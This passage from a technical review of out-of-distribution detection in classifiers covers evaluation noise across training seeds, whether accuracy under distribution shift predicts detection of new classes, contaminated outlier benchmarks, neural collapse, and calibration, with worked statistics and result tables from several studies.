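Suppose a very confident classifier gives most inputs an MSP close to 1, and the two scores are within 0.001 of each other in 20% of the pairs of a known input and an outlier. Changing the scores by 0.0005 could then move the AUROC by up to 20 points without changing any predicted label. In this worst case, the scores of all the known inputs move one way and those of all the outliers move the other, whereas random changes would partly cancel out. If few pairs have such similar scores, changes this small can hardly affect the AUROC.

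Pruning is also a form of compression, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest it doesn't have to harm detection. But they combined pruning with weight averaging and designed the procedure to improve detection, so their procedure may not be typical of compression that aims only to save memory. Developers who check only a compressed classifier's accuracy can't assume its detection is unchanged. Rerunning the outlier test takes little compute because it requires no retraining.

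### Comparisons that chance decides

Open-set recognition researchers often randomly split a dataset's classes into known and unknown, train a classifier on the known ones, and average the results of up to five such trials. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how reliable this is. They ran 1,000 trials for each of five methods on each of four datasets, using a ResNet-18. They drew five trials per method at random, recorded which method had the best average, and repeated this 10,000 times.

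Five trials were too few to identify the best method reliably, because the winner often changed between comparisons. ODIN was usually the most likely to win, but temperature scaling and OpenMax, which adds a score for an "other" class, also won a substantial share. On TinyImageNet, with one version of the area under the precision-recall curve as the measure, each of the five methods won more than 15% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the winner were picked at random.

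Each trial used a new division of the classes as well as a new seed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the seed. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Kirchheim and colleagues used 100 seeds for each of five fixed divisions. MSP's AUROC still varied considerably within every division.

They also counted how many trials a statistical test needed to find a significant difference between two methods. Five or fewer were enough in only six comparisons, and in several others even 1,000 were too few. A difference that a test can't detect in 1,000 trials is probably too small to matter in practice, but a paper with five trials could still present one of the methods as better.

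### How many runs a fair comparison needs

Repeated training runs give an average AUROC and a standard deviation s. With n runs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true average is

average ± t × s / √n

where t is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. For the ten ResNets with house numbers as outliers, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 84.35% and a standard deviation of 1.51 points, which gives an interval of about 83.3% to 85.4%. For k-nearest neighbours, the average was 76.84% and the standard deviation 14.89 points, so the interval runs from about 66% to 87%. With only three runs and the same standard deviations, the margins would be 3.8 points for the maximum logit and 37 points for k-nearest neighbours.

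Detection results are often averaged over three training runs. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) describes how the CIFAR-10 benchmark in OpenOOD specifies three pretrained networks, so the benchmark's averages and standard deviations come from only three runs. That may be enough for a detection score that is stable between runs, but it is far too few for one that varies as much as k-nearest neighbours does on these ResNets.

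To compare two training recipes that have the same standard deviation, the number of runs for each recipe should be roughly

n ≈ 16 × s² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding such a difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of two points, the standard deviations that Szyc and colleagues report lead to very different requirements:

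| Network, outliers and detector | Standard deviation | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, house numbers, maximum logit | 1.5 points | about 10 |
| ResNet, house numbers, Mahalanobis distance | 6.3 points | about 160 |
| BERT, science and technology, MSP | 11.8 points | about 560 |
| ResNet, house numbers, k-nearest neighbours | 14.9 points | about 890 |

Different studies therefore need different numbers of runs. On ImageNet, MSP's AUROC on wildlife photographs had a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points across Fang and colleagues' five DenseNets, so three runs per recipe would be enough to find a two-point difference. A sensible procedure is to train about five networks first, estimate the standard deviation for each detector, and then decide whether the planned comparison is feasible.

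Comparing two detectors usually takes fewer runs than comparing two recipes, because both detectors can score the same networks. One can then calculate the interval for their average difference from the differences on each network, which removes any variation they share. For example, maximum logit and energy each varied by 4.8 points over the ten ResNets, but their averages differed by less than 0.1 point and they rose and fell together during training.

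Szyc and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and every relevant detail of training, but acknowledge that repeated runs take a lot of compute for large networks. Averages over seeds are most useful to people who develop training recipes and detectors. Someone who has downloaded a trained classifier needs to know how well that particular network detects outliers. Testing it directly on 10,000 relevant outliers takes little compute, and the resampling experiment suggests that the choice of pictures would change the result by only about a point.

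## Whether accuracy under shift goes together with detecting new classes

Miller and colleagues found that accuracy under shift often rises with ID accuracy, and Galil and colleagues found that detection tends to rise with ID accuracy as well. These two correlations don't guarantee that classifiers that are more accurate on blurred images, drawings or photos from a new camera are also better at detecting new classes.

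### Why the two correlations do not chain

Let r be the correlation between accuracy under shift and ID accuracy, and s the correlation between ID accuracy and detection AUROC, both for the same classifiers. The correlation between accuracy under shift and detection is then at least

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

and at most the same expression with a plus sign.

The limits can be derived geometrically. Once its average is subtracted from every entry, each of the three lists of results can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per classifier. The correlation between two lists is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8°, and one of 0.65 to an angle of 49.5°. The arrows for accuracy under shift and detection can therefore be up to 75.3° apart, the sum of those two angles, so their correlation can be as low as about 0.25.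 If s is 0.4 instead of 0.65, the arrows can be 92.3° apart, and the correlation can be slightly negative.

| r | s | Lowest possible correlation | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.49 | 0.65 | −0.34 | 0.98 |

The r of 0.998 corresponds to Miller and colleagues' line for ImageNet-V2, and 0.49 is the average that Wenzel and colleagues found over many tasks. The s of 0.65 comes from Galil and colleagues. The values come from different classifiers and kinds of correlation, so the ranges are only illustrative. They suggest that the two-step inference is fairly safe for a shift as mild as a rebuilt ImageNet test set, but not for shifts that scatter classifiers more widely around the line.

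The lowest possible value is above zero only if r² + s² is greater than 1. If r is 0.9, s must exceed 0.44, but s was between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of Galil and colleagues' classifiers.

Accuracy under shift and detection can be negatively correlated even when each is positively correlated with ID accuracy. For example, four classifiers could rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by ID accuracy, 2, 1, 4, 3 by accuracy under shift and 1, 4, 2, 3 by detection. ID accuracy then has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with accuracy under shift and 0.4 with detection, but the correlation between accuracy under shift and detection is −0.4.

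If accuracy under shift and detection were related only through ID accuracy, their correlation would be rs, or about 0.59 for the second row of the table. It would be lower if whatever makes some classifiers unusually accurate under shift also made them worse at detection.

### What a detector should do with a shifted picture

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a shifted picture of a known class. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) built a benchmark that tests covariate shift and semantic shift separately, and they count flagging as a success in both cases. Their example is a car's vision system trained on daytime pictures. It should warn of an unknown class when a bicycle appears, and also warn at night, when the objects are familiar but its labels are less reliable.

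The covariate-shift datasets are ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather and digital faults to ImageNet pictures, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The semantic-shift datasets are Vaze and colleagues' easy and hard new classes, along with held-out kinds of bird, car and aircraft. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit as the score, averaged over five runs.

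| Training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | Easy new classes | Hard new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 67.9% | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| ARPL | 82.8% | 63.9% | 79.9% | 74.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, with pictures of places | 80.5% | 61.8% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, with 15 million varied pictures | 82.0% | 64.1% | 79.4% | 72.6% |

ARPL learns points in feature space that lie far from all the known classes. Outlier Exposure adds outlier images to the training data and trains the network to give every known class the same probability on them. With ordinary training, the detector was better at separating normal photographs from renditions of known classes than from hard new classes.

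Wang and colleagues also related detection to accuracy, but they used ID accuracy. The correlation was positive on small datasets and negative on large ones. The evidence for the negative correlation is weak, because they fitted the trend to only the four training methods in the table, averaging over detectors. With four methods, even exactly opposite rankings on accuracy and detection would occur by chance one time in 24. Two of the methods use Outlier Exposure, whose success depended on how closely its extra pictures resembled the test outliers, so the choice of those pictures may have influenced the trend. They left three versions of CLIP out of the fit, and only the one with a newly trained last layer on unchanged features was close to the trend.

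A comparison in Wang and colleagues' supplement is easier to interpret. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ARPL under two schedules. One gave an ID accuracy of 93.0% and an average AUROC of 90.2% with the maximum logit. The other gave a lower accuracy, 91.0%, but a higher AUROC, 95.1%. They conclude that the linear relationship Vaze and colleagues found for open-set recognition may not hold for outliers from other datasets.

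They also propose outlier-aware accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system handles correctly at a given threshold. The system handles an input correctly if it accepts the input and labels it correctly, or if it flags an input from the shifted data that the classifier would have mislabeled. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 blurred pictures correctly, and a detector flags 25 of the 40 mistakes and 5 of the correct answers. The outlier-aware accuracy is then 80%, because the system handles 55 + 25 = 80 pictures correctly. Flagging every picture would give 40%, and flagging none would give 60%.

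The ordinary network's outlier-aware accuracy, averaged over all thresholds, was 66.1% with MSP, 65.8% with the maximum logit and 65.5% with energy. Energy and the maximum logit were more than six points better than MSP at flagging renditions, but this advantage disappeared under outlier-aware accuracy, which counts accepting a correctly labelled rendition as a success. Because this measure includes accuracy, it can't be used to test whether accuracy predicts detection.

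### When shifted pictures count as known

Zhang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and that flagging it discards a prediction that may be correct. Their full-spectrum test therefore adds shifted pictures of known classes, taken from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, to the known inputs and leaves the outliers unchanged.

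With this change, most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near outliers. For a ResNet-50 with MSP, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, lost the least on near outliers, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. It was worse than MSP on the standard test but better on the full-spectrum one.

The full-spectrum test has 45,000 ordinary pictures and 50,000 shifted ones (10,000 from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2). The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for these two groups, weighted by their size, so MSP's fall to 60.8% implies an AUROC of about 47% for the shifted pictures alone. This means that MSP rated a shifted picture of a known class as more unfamiliar than a near outlier slightly more than half the time.

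### Accuracy under shift and detection in seven networks

Zhang and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 networks trained with the ordinary recipe and with six kinds of data augmentation. Their results allow a small direct test of whether accuracy under shift goes together with detection. The accuracies they list beside the full-spectrum results appear to combine ordinary and shifted pictures, because the ordinary network's accuracy falls from 76.2% to 54.4%. On that reading, its accuracy x on the shifted pictures satisfies

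54.35 = (45 × 76.18 + 50 × x) / 95

which gives 34.7%. The same calculation for the other networks gives the second column below. All the AUROCs are for MSP.

| Training | ID accuracy | Accuracy under shift | AUROC, near outliers | AUROC, far outliers | AUROC, near outliers, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 34.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 60.8% |
| RandAugment | 76.9% | 36.4% | 76.6% | 85.3% | 61.4% |
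| RegMixup | 76.7% | 36.5% | 77.0% | 86.3% | 61.3% |
| StyleAugment | 74.7% | 38.1% | 75.8% | 85.7% | 62.1% |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 39.1% | 76.9% | 85.6% | 62.5% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 39.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 63.1% |
| DeepAugment | 76.8% | 40.8% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 63.5% |

StyleAugment lowered in-distribution accuracy by 1.5 points but raised accuracy under shift by 3.4. Across the seven networks, the two accuracies had a Spearman correlation of only 0.46, so it is uncertain here whether accuracy under shift can be inferred from in-distribution accuracy.

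The next table gives Spearman correlations calculated from these results and from Zhang and colleagues' results for ReAct and ASH. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and scores the input using the rest.

| Detector and outliers | Correlation with accuracy under shift | Correlation with ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, near | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| ReAct, near | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| ASH, near | 0.54 | 0.86 |
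| MSP, far | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| ReAct, far | −0.29 | 0.21 |
| ASH, far | −0.36 | 0.04 |
| MSP, near, full-spectrum | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MSP, far, full-spectrum | 0.93 | 0.18 |

With seven networks, a Spearman correlation must be at least about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. On the standard tests, none of the correlations with accuracy under shift reaches that, and two are negative. Each recipe has only one network, and some of the differences in AUROC are small enough to be due to the random seed. The results are therefore compatible with a moderate positive relationship for near outliers and no relationship for far ones.

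On the full-spectrum tests, MSP's AUROC closely follows accuracy under shift. This is partly because MSP tends to give misclassified inputs low scores, and a network with higher accuracy under shift misclassifies fewer of the known inputs. From the ordinary recipe to DeepAugment, accuracy over all the known inputs rose by about 3.5 points. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, correctly classified inputs had an AUROC 23 points higher on average than misclassified ones. If the same gap applies here, the rise in accuracy adds about 0.8 points to the overall AUROC. The observed gain was 2.7 points, so most of it must have another cause, unless the gap is much wider for shifted pictures.

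Whether accuracy under shift predicts detection therefore depends strongly on what the detector is supposed to do with shifted pictures. Accuracy under shift is much more worth checking if the detector should accept them than if it only needs to separate new classes from ordinary test data.

### How a change of style affects detection

A simple model helps explain these results. Suppose an input's familiarity score drops by A when its class is new and by B when its style is new. The score then drops by B for a rendition of a known class, by A for a near outlier in the usual style, and by A + B for a far outlier that is new in both class and style.

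| | Rendition of a known class | Near outlier | Far outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A = 1, B = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, no threshold can both accept the rendition and flag the near outlier. In the second row, a threshold can do both, but the far outlier stands out less than in the first row. Training a network to ignore style reduces B. This should help when the detector has to accept shifted pictures and make little difference for near outliers on the standard test, but it may hurt detection of far ones.

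The negative correlations for ReAct and ASH on far outliers fit this account, though seven networks are too few to confirm it. MSP's positive correlation could also fit if MSP depends less on style and so loses less. Zhang and colleagues noticed that augmentation didn't clearly help with far outliers on the full-spectrum test, but they didn't determine why.

The conflict isn't inevitable, since training could also increase A. Zhang and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and one using features from DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels. The DINOv2 version had higher ID accuracy and detected both near and far outliers better, whether or not the known inputs included shifted pictures. But its pretraining pictures may have included the classes treated as new.

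### Known classes photographed elsewhere

Wang and colleagues found renditions easier to flag than hard new classes, but this may be because 41.6% of the pictures in the collection of hard outliers contain a known object (see the section on the earlier correlations). If those pictures scored like ordinary ImageNet pictures, their AUROC would be 50%, and the overall AUROC of 75.1% would imply about 93% for the true outliers, which is higher than the 86.7% for renditions. The assumption is extreme, because a known object in the background probably lowers the score somewhat, but it shows that removing these pictures could reverse the comparison.

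Other collections have the same problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 59.5% of the pictures in an outlier collection drawn from Places, a dataset of scenes, and in 57.0% of those in Species, a collection of living things. The figure was only 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for a collection of plants.

The Places collection includes pictures of hayfields, for example, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Such a picture is really a covariate-shifted picture of a known class, and the benchmark treats accepting it as an error. This penalises the classifiers that are most accurate under shift. If a share q of the supposed outliers show known classes, then

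measured AUROC = (1 − q) × AUROC on new classes + q × AUROC on the known objects

Suppose two classifiers both have an AUROC of 90% on new classes. The first recognises known objects in any setting, so it scores them like ordinary known inputs, and its AUROC on them is 50%. The second has trouble with known objects in unusual settings, and its AUROC on those is 80%. If 59.5% of the outliers are actually known objects, as in the Places collection, the measured AUROC is 66% for the first classifier and 84% for the second. An experiment with such outliers could find that accuracy under shift harms detection even if it has no effect on detecting new classes.

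Cleaning the data also has a large effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known objects from their samples of four collections and re-evaluated a vision transformer. On Species, the share of outliers mistaken for known inputs fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained a known object.

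### A cleaner test of style against class

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD, a collection that changes the class while keeping the style as constant as possible. They took all the pictures from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet, and removed the known classes and any broader or narrower versions of them. They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy of names is unreliable there. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed as a broader version of "cattle". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six hours checking for wrong labels. The result has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

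Yang and colleagues tested 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using these as the outliers. The known inputs are shifted pictures in the first three columns of the table and ordinary pictures in the last column.

| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
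| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 79.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 64.8% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% | 59.3% |

An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually scores a shifted picture of a known class as less familiar than a picture of a new class. Every detector fell below 50% on renditions and sketches. MSP came closest to 50%, which supports the suggestion that it depends less on style than the others. The researchers had removed known objects from the outliers, so contamination can't explain these results.

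Renditions might differ more from ImageNet photographs than the new classes do. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each picture's distance from the closest ImageNet picture, using features from a separate network trained without labels on other images. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance. At the same distance, energy, ReAct and ViM still flagged renditions more readily than new classes.

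Some detectors can score a picture as much less familiar after a change that doesn't stop the classifier from labelling it correctly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an ostrich picture that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with nearly 100% confidence. Four detectors scored it as more familiar than 99% of the outliers in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in, the label was still correct and the confidence was 98%, higher than for 95.3% of the outliers. But the picture now scored as more familiar than only 83.7% of the outliers by energy, and about 61% by ViM and ReAct.

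Yang and colleagues also applied detectors to five ResNet-50 networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has no known classes, so they argue that every AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROC was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but heavily blurred pictures scored as unfamiliar, and noisy pictures and renditions scored as familiar. The style of a picture can therefore affect these scores even when the network has learned nothing. Trained networks instead scored renditions as unfamiliar, so this test doesn't explain that result.

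Differences in style may also have exaggerated some of the progress in detection. On OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from another source, the maximum logit's AUROC was 3.3 points higher than MSP's, and ViM's was 4.3 points higher. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's AUROC was 0.7 points higher than MSP's, and ViM's was no higher.

### Letting the classifier's errors decide

Jaeger and colleagues propose judging detectors by the classifier errors they catch, which avoids arguing over whether a detector should flag shifted pictures. Under this approach, a detector should accept a blurry picture of a dog that the classifier labels "dog", flag one that it labels "cat", and flag every picture of a new class. Yang and colleagues attribute the approach to several groups, including Averly and Chao, who describe it as a model-specific view of detection.

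Measured this way, MSP's AUROC with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD rose from 48.0% to 76.1%, and the maximum logit's rose from 40.4% to 68.9%. MSP's scores therefore help identify which renditions the classifier gets right, even though they don't separate renditions as a whole from new classes.

But classifiers make different errors, so a correlation between accuracy under shift and this AUROC would not show whether more accurate classifiers are better at recognising new classes.

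### Detectors that learn one collection of outliers

A detector's designer can also fit it to examples of outliers, and it may then learn features peculiar to those examples. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the effect of this. They split each collection of outliers in half and scored detectors on one half, after fitting them either to the other half or to different collections. They used 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

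| Detector | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to outliers | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear, from 13 summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear, from all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The detector that used all the features performed excellently when the outliers came from a collection it had learned from, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse on a new collection than the detector that had never used outliers. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation collection didn't cause this problem, so the result isn't evidence against modest tuning.

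For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss. Let Δ be the difference between the average outlier and the average known input, measured relative to the spread of the data, and θ the angle between this difference and the average difference for the other collections. The separation that the detector loses on a new collection is

‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

A separation of d converts to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), so a separation of 2 gives 92%. Lee and Kang measured an average cos θ of 0.91 for detectors without information about which known class an input resembles. At that value, a new collection reduces the separation from 2 to 1.82 and the AUROC to 90%. For detectors with that information, the average cos θ was 0.42, which reduces the separation to 0.84 and the AUROC to 72%.

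Such a detector can therefore learn more than style. In one comparison, two detectors received the same distances to the class averages, but one received them sorted by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the sorted version lost 3.1 points on a new collection and the unsorted version lost 8.3. A collection of plants may lie near different known classes from a collection of textures, and a detector can use that difference without learning anything about novelty in general.

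Lee and Kang didn't study how a classifier's accuracy affects detection, but their results matter for experiments that do, because the score of a detector fitted to the test collection measures how easily that collection can be recognised from the classifier's features. Classifiers ranked by that score may rank differently on other new classes.

### Neural collapse and two meanings of generalisation

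Another argument for a trade-off is based on neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features for each class to shrink towards a single point as training continues. When the collapse is complete, the points for the different classes are equally far apart, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle. The last layer's weights line up with these points, and the classifier in effect chooses the class whose point is nearest to the input's features.

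In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue that neural collapse, the tight grouping of known inputs, helps detection by leaving more room for outliers, but harms what they call OOD generalisation. They measured detection and generalisation in different layers of a VGG17, a convolutional network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. With four outlier datasets, the strength of collapse in a layer had a correlation of 0.77 with detection and −0.60 with generalisation.

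They use "generalisation" to mean transfer to new tasks. To measure it, they trained a new classifier on a layer's features to recognise the classes of another dataset, and tested its accuracy on that dataset. They did not measure accuracy under shift, which would require the original classifier to label its original classes in altered pictures. They note this difference from earlier work.

The two correlations also leave the trade-off slightly uncertain. If they cover the same layers, the limits given at the start of this section allow any correlation between detection and transfer from −0.97 to 0.05. A trade-off is likely, but it is between the layers of one network, and we can't use it to judge which of two trained classifiers is the better detector.

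Harun and colleagues' remedy is to use separate layers for the two purposes. Their network has an encoder, whose features serve for transfer, followed by a projector, which feeds the classifier and serves for detection. To prevent collapse in the encoder, they add a term to the training loss:

−(1/N) Σₙ log(distance from feature list n to its nearest neighbour in the batch)

Here N is the number of examples in the batch, and the feature vectors all have length 1. A nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.1 contributes 2.3 to the sum, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.6, so the penalty grows without limit as the features converge to a single point. The projector's weights are fixed in the equally spaced arrangement of complete collapse, which encourages tight groups in that layer. Harun and colleagues report that the combined method does well at both detection and transfer across several datasets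 and architectures.

Their results don't imply that collapse lowers accuracy under shift. A classifier of dogs and cars can discard the details needed to recognise a new kind of bird and still label a blurry dog correctly. A network that mapped sharp and blurry dogs to the same point could have both collapse and high accuracy under shift. How well it detected new classes would then depend on where it mapped them. Li, Lu and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks mapped dogs among the cats, so mapping all the cats to one point would help only if the dogs weren't mapped there too.

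## Whether other measurements predict detection better than accuracy

A developer who has no suitable outliers would like to forecast detection from measurements on known inputs alone, such as ID accuracy, calibration or the geometry of the features. A correlation within one collection of classifiers is weak support for any of these measurements, because if researchers try enough of them, one will fit that collection by chance. This also applies to ID ranking ability, which predicted detection better than ID accuracy did among Galil and colleagues' most accurate classifiers. A stricter test is to fit the forecast on some classifiers and apply it unchanged to others.

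### Calibration

In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) measured calibration and detection for ten methods on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers. Their own method, also called VOLTA, labels a picture by comparing its features with one learned prototype per class. The table gives results for six of the methods, averaged over three seeds. The hyperbolic classifier measures distances to its prototypes in a curved space, and SWAG averages the predictions of networks sampled around the end of a training run.

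| Method | ID accuracy | ECE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 87.7% | 1.0% | 80.2% |
| Dropout | 87.2% | 1.9% | 84.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 87.0% | 2.7% | 77.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.5% | 4.5% | 85.6% |
| Hyperbolic classifier | 87.1% | 9.2% | 86.1% |
| SWAG | 88.4% | 9.4% | 79.8% |

Ray and Srivastava see a fundamental trade-off in which methods that separate outliers very well tend to be overconfident on known inputs. The hyperbolic classifier fits this pattern. Dropout doesn't, because its ECE is 1.9% in their results table, the second lowest of the ten methods, although their text puts it above 4%. Across all ten methods, ECE and AUROC have a Spearman correlation of 0.28, so worse calibration went with slightly better detection, but with ten methods a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. ID accuracy predicted detection no better, with a correlation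 of 0.15.

The comparison also mixes differences between classifiers with differences between detection scores. Temperature scaling and Mahalanobis distance both start from an ordinary network of the same design, so the eight-point difference in their AUROC mostly reflects the choice of score. VOLTA uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the others learn from CIFAR-10 alone.

Ray and Srivastava's experiments on VOLTA's components are easier to interpret because they change one part at a time. Fixing the temperature at 1 lowered ECE from 2.4% to 0.7% and AUROC from 83.3% to 82.0%. Using a shallower network raised ECE to 3.2% and left AUROC at 83.3%. Both experiments changed calibration with little effect on detection, and neither change in AUROC was significant over three seeds.

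*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports something similar for training. Adding a penalty for poor calibration improved ID calibration but did not help detection, whereas a separate step that lowers confidence on outliers helped a great deal. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), by contrast, a random-set network, which can assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single ones, had both the best calibration (lowest ECE) and the best detection (highest AUROC) of the models compared. That network is designed to represent epistemic uncertainty, so its detection may come from that design rather than from its calibration. Li and colleagues doubt that even such designs solve the underlying problem, because uncertainty about an input's label is not the same as the input being novel.

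These results give little reason to use ECE to predict detection performance. Krumpl and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.17 between ECE and AUROC, and the relationship changes direction from one comparison to another. None of these studies fitted a forecast on some models and tested it on others.

### Measuring the geometry of the features

Neural collapse, the shrinking of each class's features towards a single point, can be more or less complete. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, give formulas for measuring it. One compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

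Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and C is the number of classes. The dagger denotes a generalised inverse, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula is the variance within classes divided by C times the variance between them. Its value approaches zero as the features in each class collapse to their class average.

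Another measure is how much the class averages differ in their distance from the overall average. It is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean, so equal distances give 0, and distances of 9, 10 and 11 give 0.08. These calculations require only training data.

There is some reason to expect collapse to help detection. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite earlier work by Haas and colleagues in which collapsed networks were better detectors, and they also observed that the average feature vector of the outliers becomes nearly perpendicular to the class averages as training continues. But measuring that angle requires outliers, and their average can be perpendicular to the class averages even when each outlier is close to a class. For example, if two classes lie at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and the outliers are split equally between (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average outlier is at (0,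 1), which is perpendicular to both classes.

### Predicting which detectors will be competitive

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use the geometry only to predict which of 22 detectors will do better than the others on a given classifier, not how well any of them will do. Their method therefore recommends detectors even for a classifier on which all of them perform poorly.

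Their training examples are VGG-13 networks, an older convolutional design, trained on four sets of small pictures with three training methods. They sort the outlier collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the known classes in CLIP's features. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. For each VGG-13 configuration and outlier group, they rank the detectors over five seeds and use statistical tests to find the top group, whose members they can't tell apart from the winner.
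2. They compute eight measures of collapse on the training data. One is the spread within classes. Six describe how equal the lengths and angles are, and how wide the angles are, for the class averages and for the last layer's weights. The eighth is how far those weights are from lining up with the class averages.
3. They standardise each measure within the architecture, so that a value shows where a network stands among others of its kind.
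4. For each detector they fit a logistic regression, which turns the eight numbers into a probability that the detector belongs to the top group.
5. For a new classifier, they shortlist every detector with a probability of at least 0.5.

For detector m and measures φ₁ to φ₈, the regression is

pₘ = 1 / (1 + exp(−bₘ − Σⱼ βₘⱼφⱼ))

The fitting uses outliers only on the VGG-13 networks, so none are needed for a new classifier. However, standardising the new classifier's measures requires their average and spread over several networks of the same architecture, and someone who has downloaded a single network may not have the others.

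Some of the fitted weights make sense. The regression favours CTM, which scores an input by the angle between its features and the class averages, when collapse is strong and the last layer's weights line up with those averages. When the last layer's weights point elsewhere, it favours fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. Those boundaries then contain information that the class averages lack. For several other detectors, the fitted weights are close to zero, so the geometry has very little effect on those detectors' place on a shortlist.

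### Whether the geometry adds anything to ID performance

Before making predictions, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier checked whether networks with similar geometry have similar detector rankings. For every pair of networks, they calculated the distance between the two networks' values on the eight measures, and 1 − ρ, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the detector rankings on the two networks. The correlation between these two distances was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.70 for a group of fine-tuned vision transformers.

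Networks that have trained further tend to be both more collapsed and more accurate, so the geometry could be an indirect measure of accuracy. The researchers therefore controlled for ID performance, using a measure that combines the error rate with how well MSP ranks the errors, rather than ID accuracy alone. The correlations fell only to between 0.32 and 0.59, and all stayed significant.

Controlling for the training dataset weakened the correlations more, leaving 0.31 to 0.41 in three of the groups and none in the fourth. Among the vision transformers, controlling for ID performance, dataset and learning rate together reduced the correlation to 0.09, which is not significant. Geometry probably contains information about detector rankings that ID performance lacks, but some of the association comes from differences between datasets and training settings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did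 not fit the same regressions to ID accuracy, so their transfer test can't show that geometry is a better predictor than accuracy.

### Regret

They judge a shortlist by its regret, the difference between the best detector on the list and the best of all 22. They compare detectors by AUGRC, which is related to the AURC from the section on misclassified inputs. AUGRC is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over thresholds, so lower is better. They leave out known inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the score measures only how well a detector separates outliers from correctly classified inputs.

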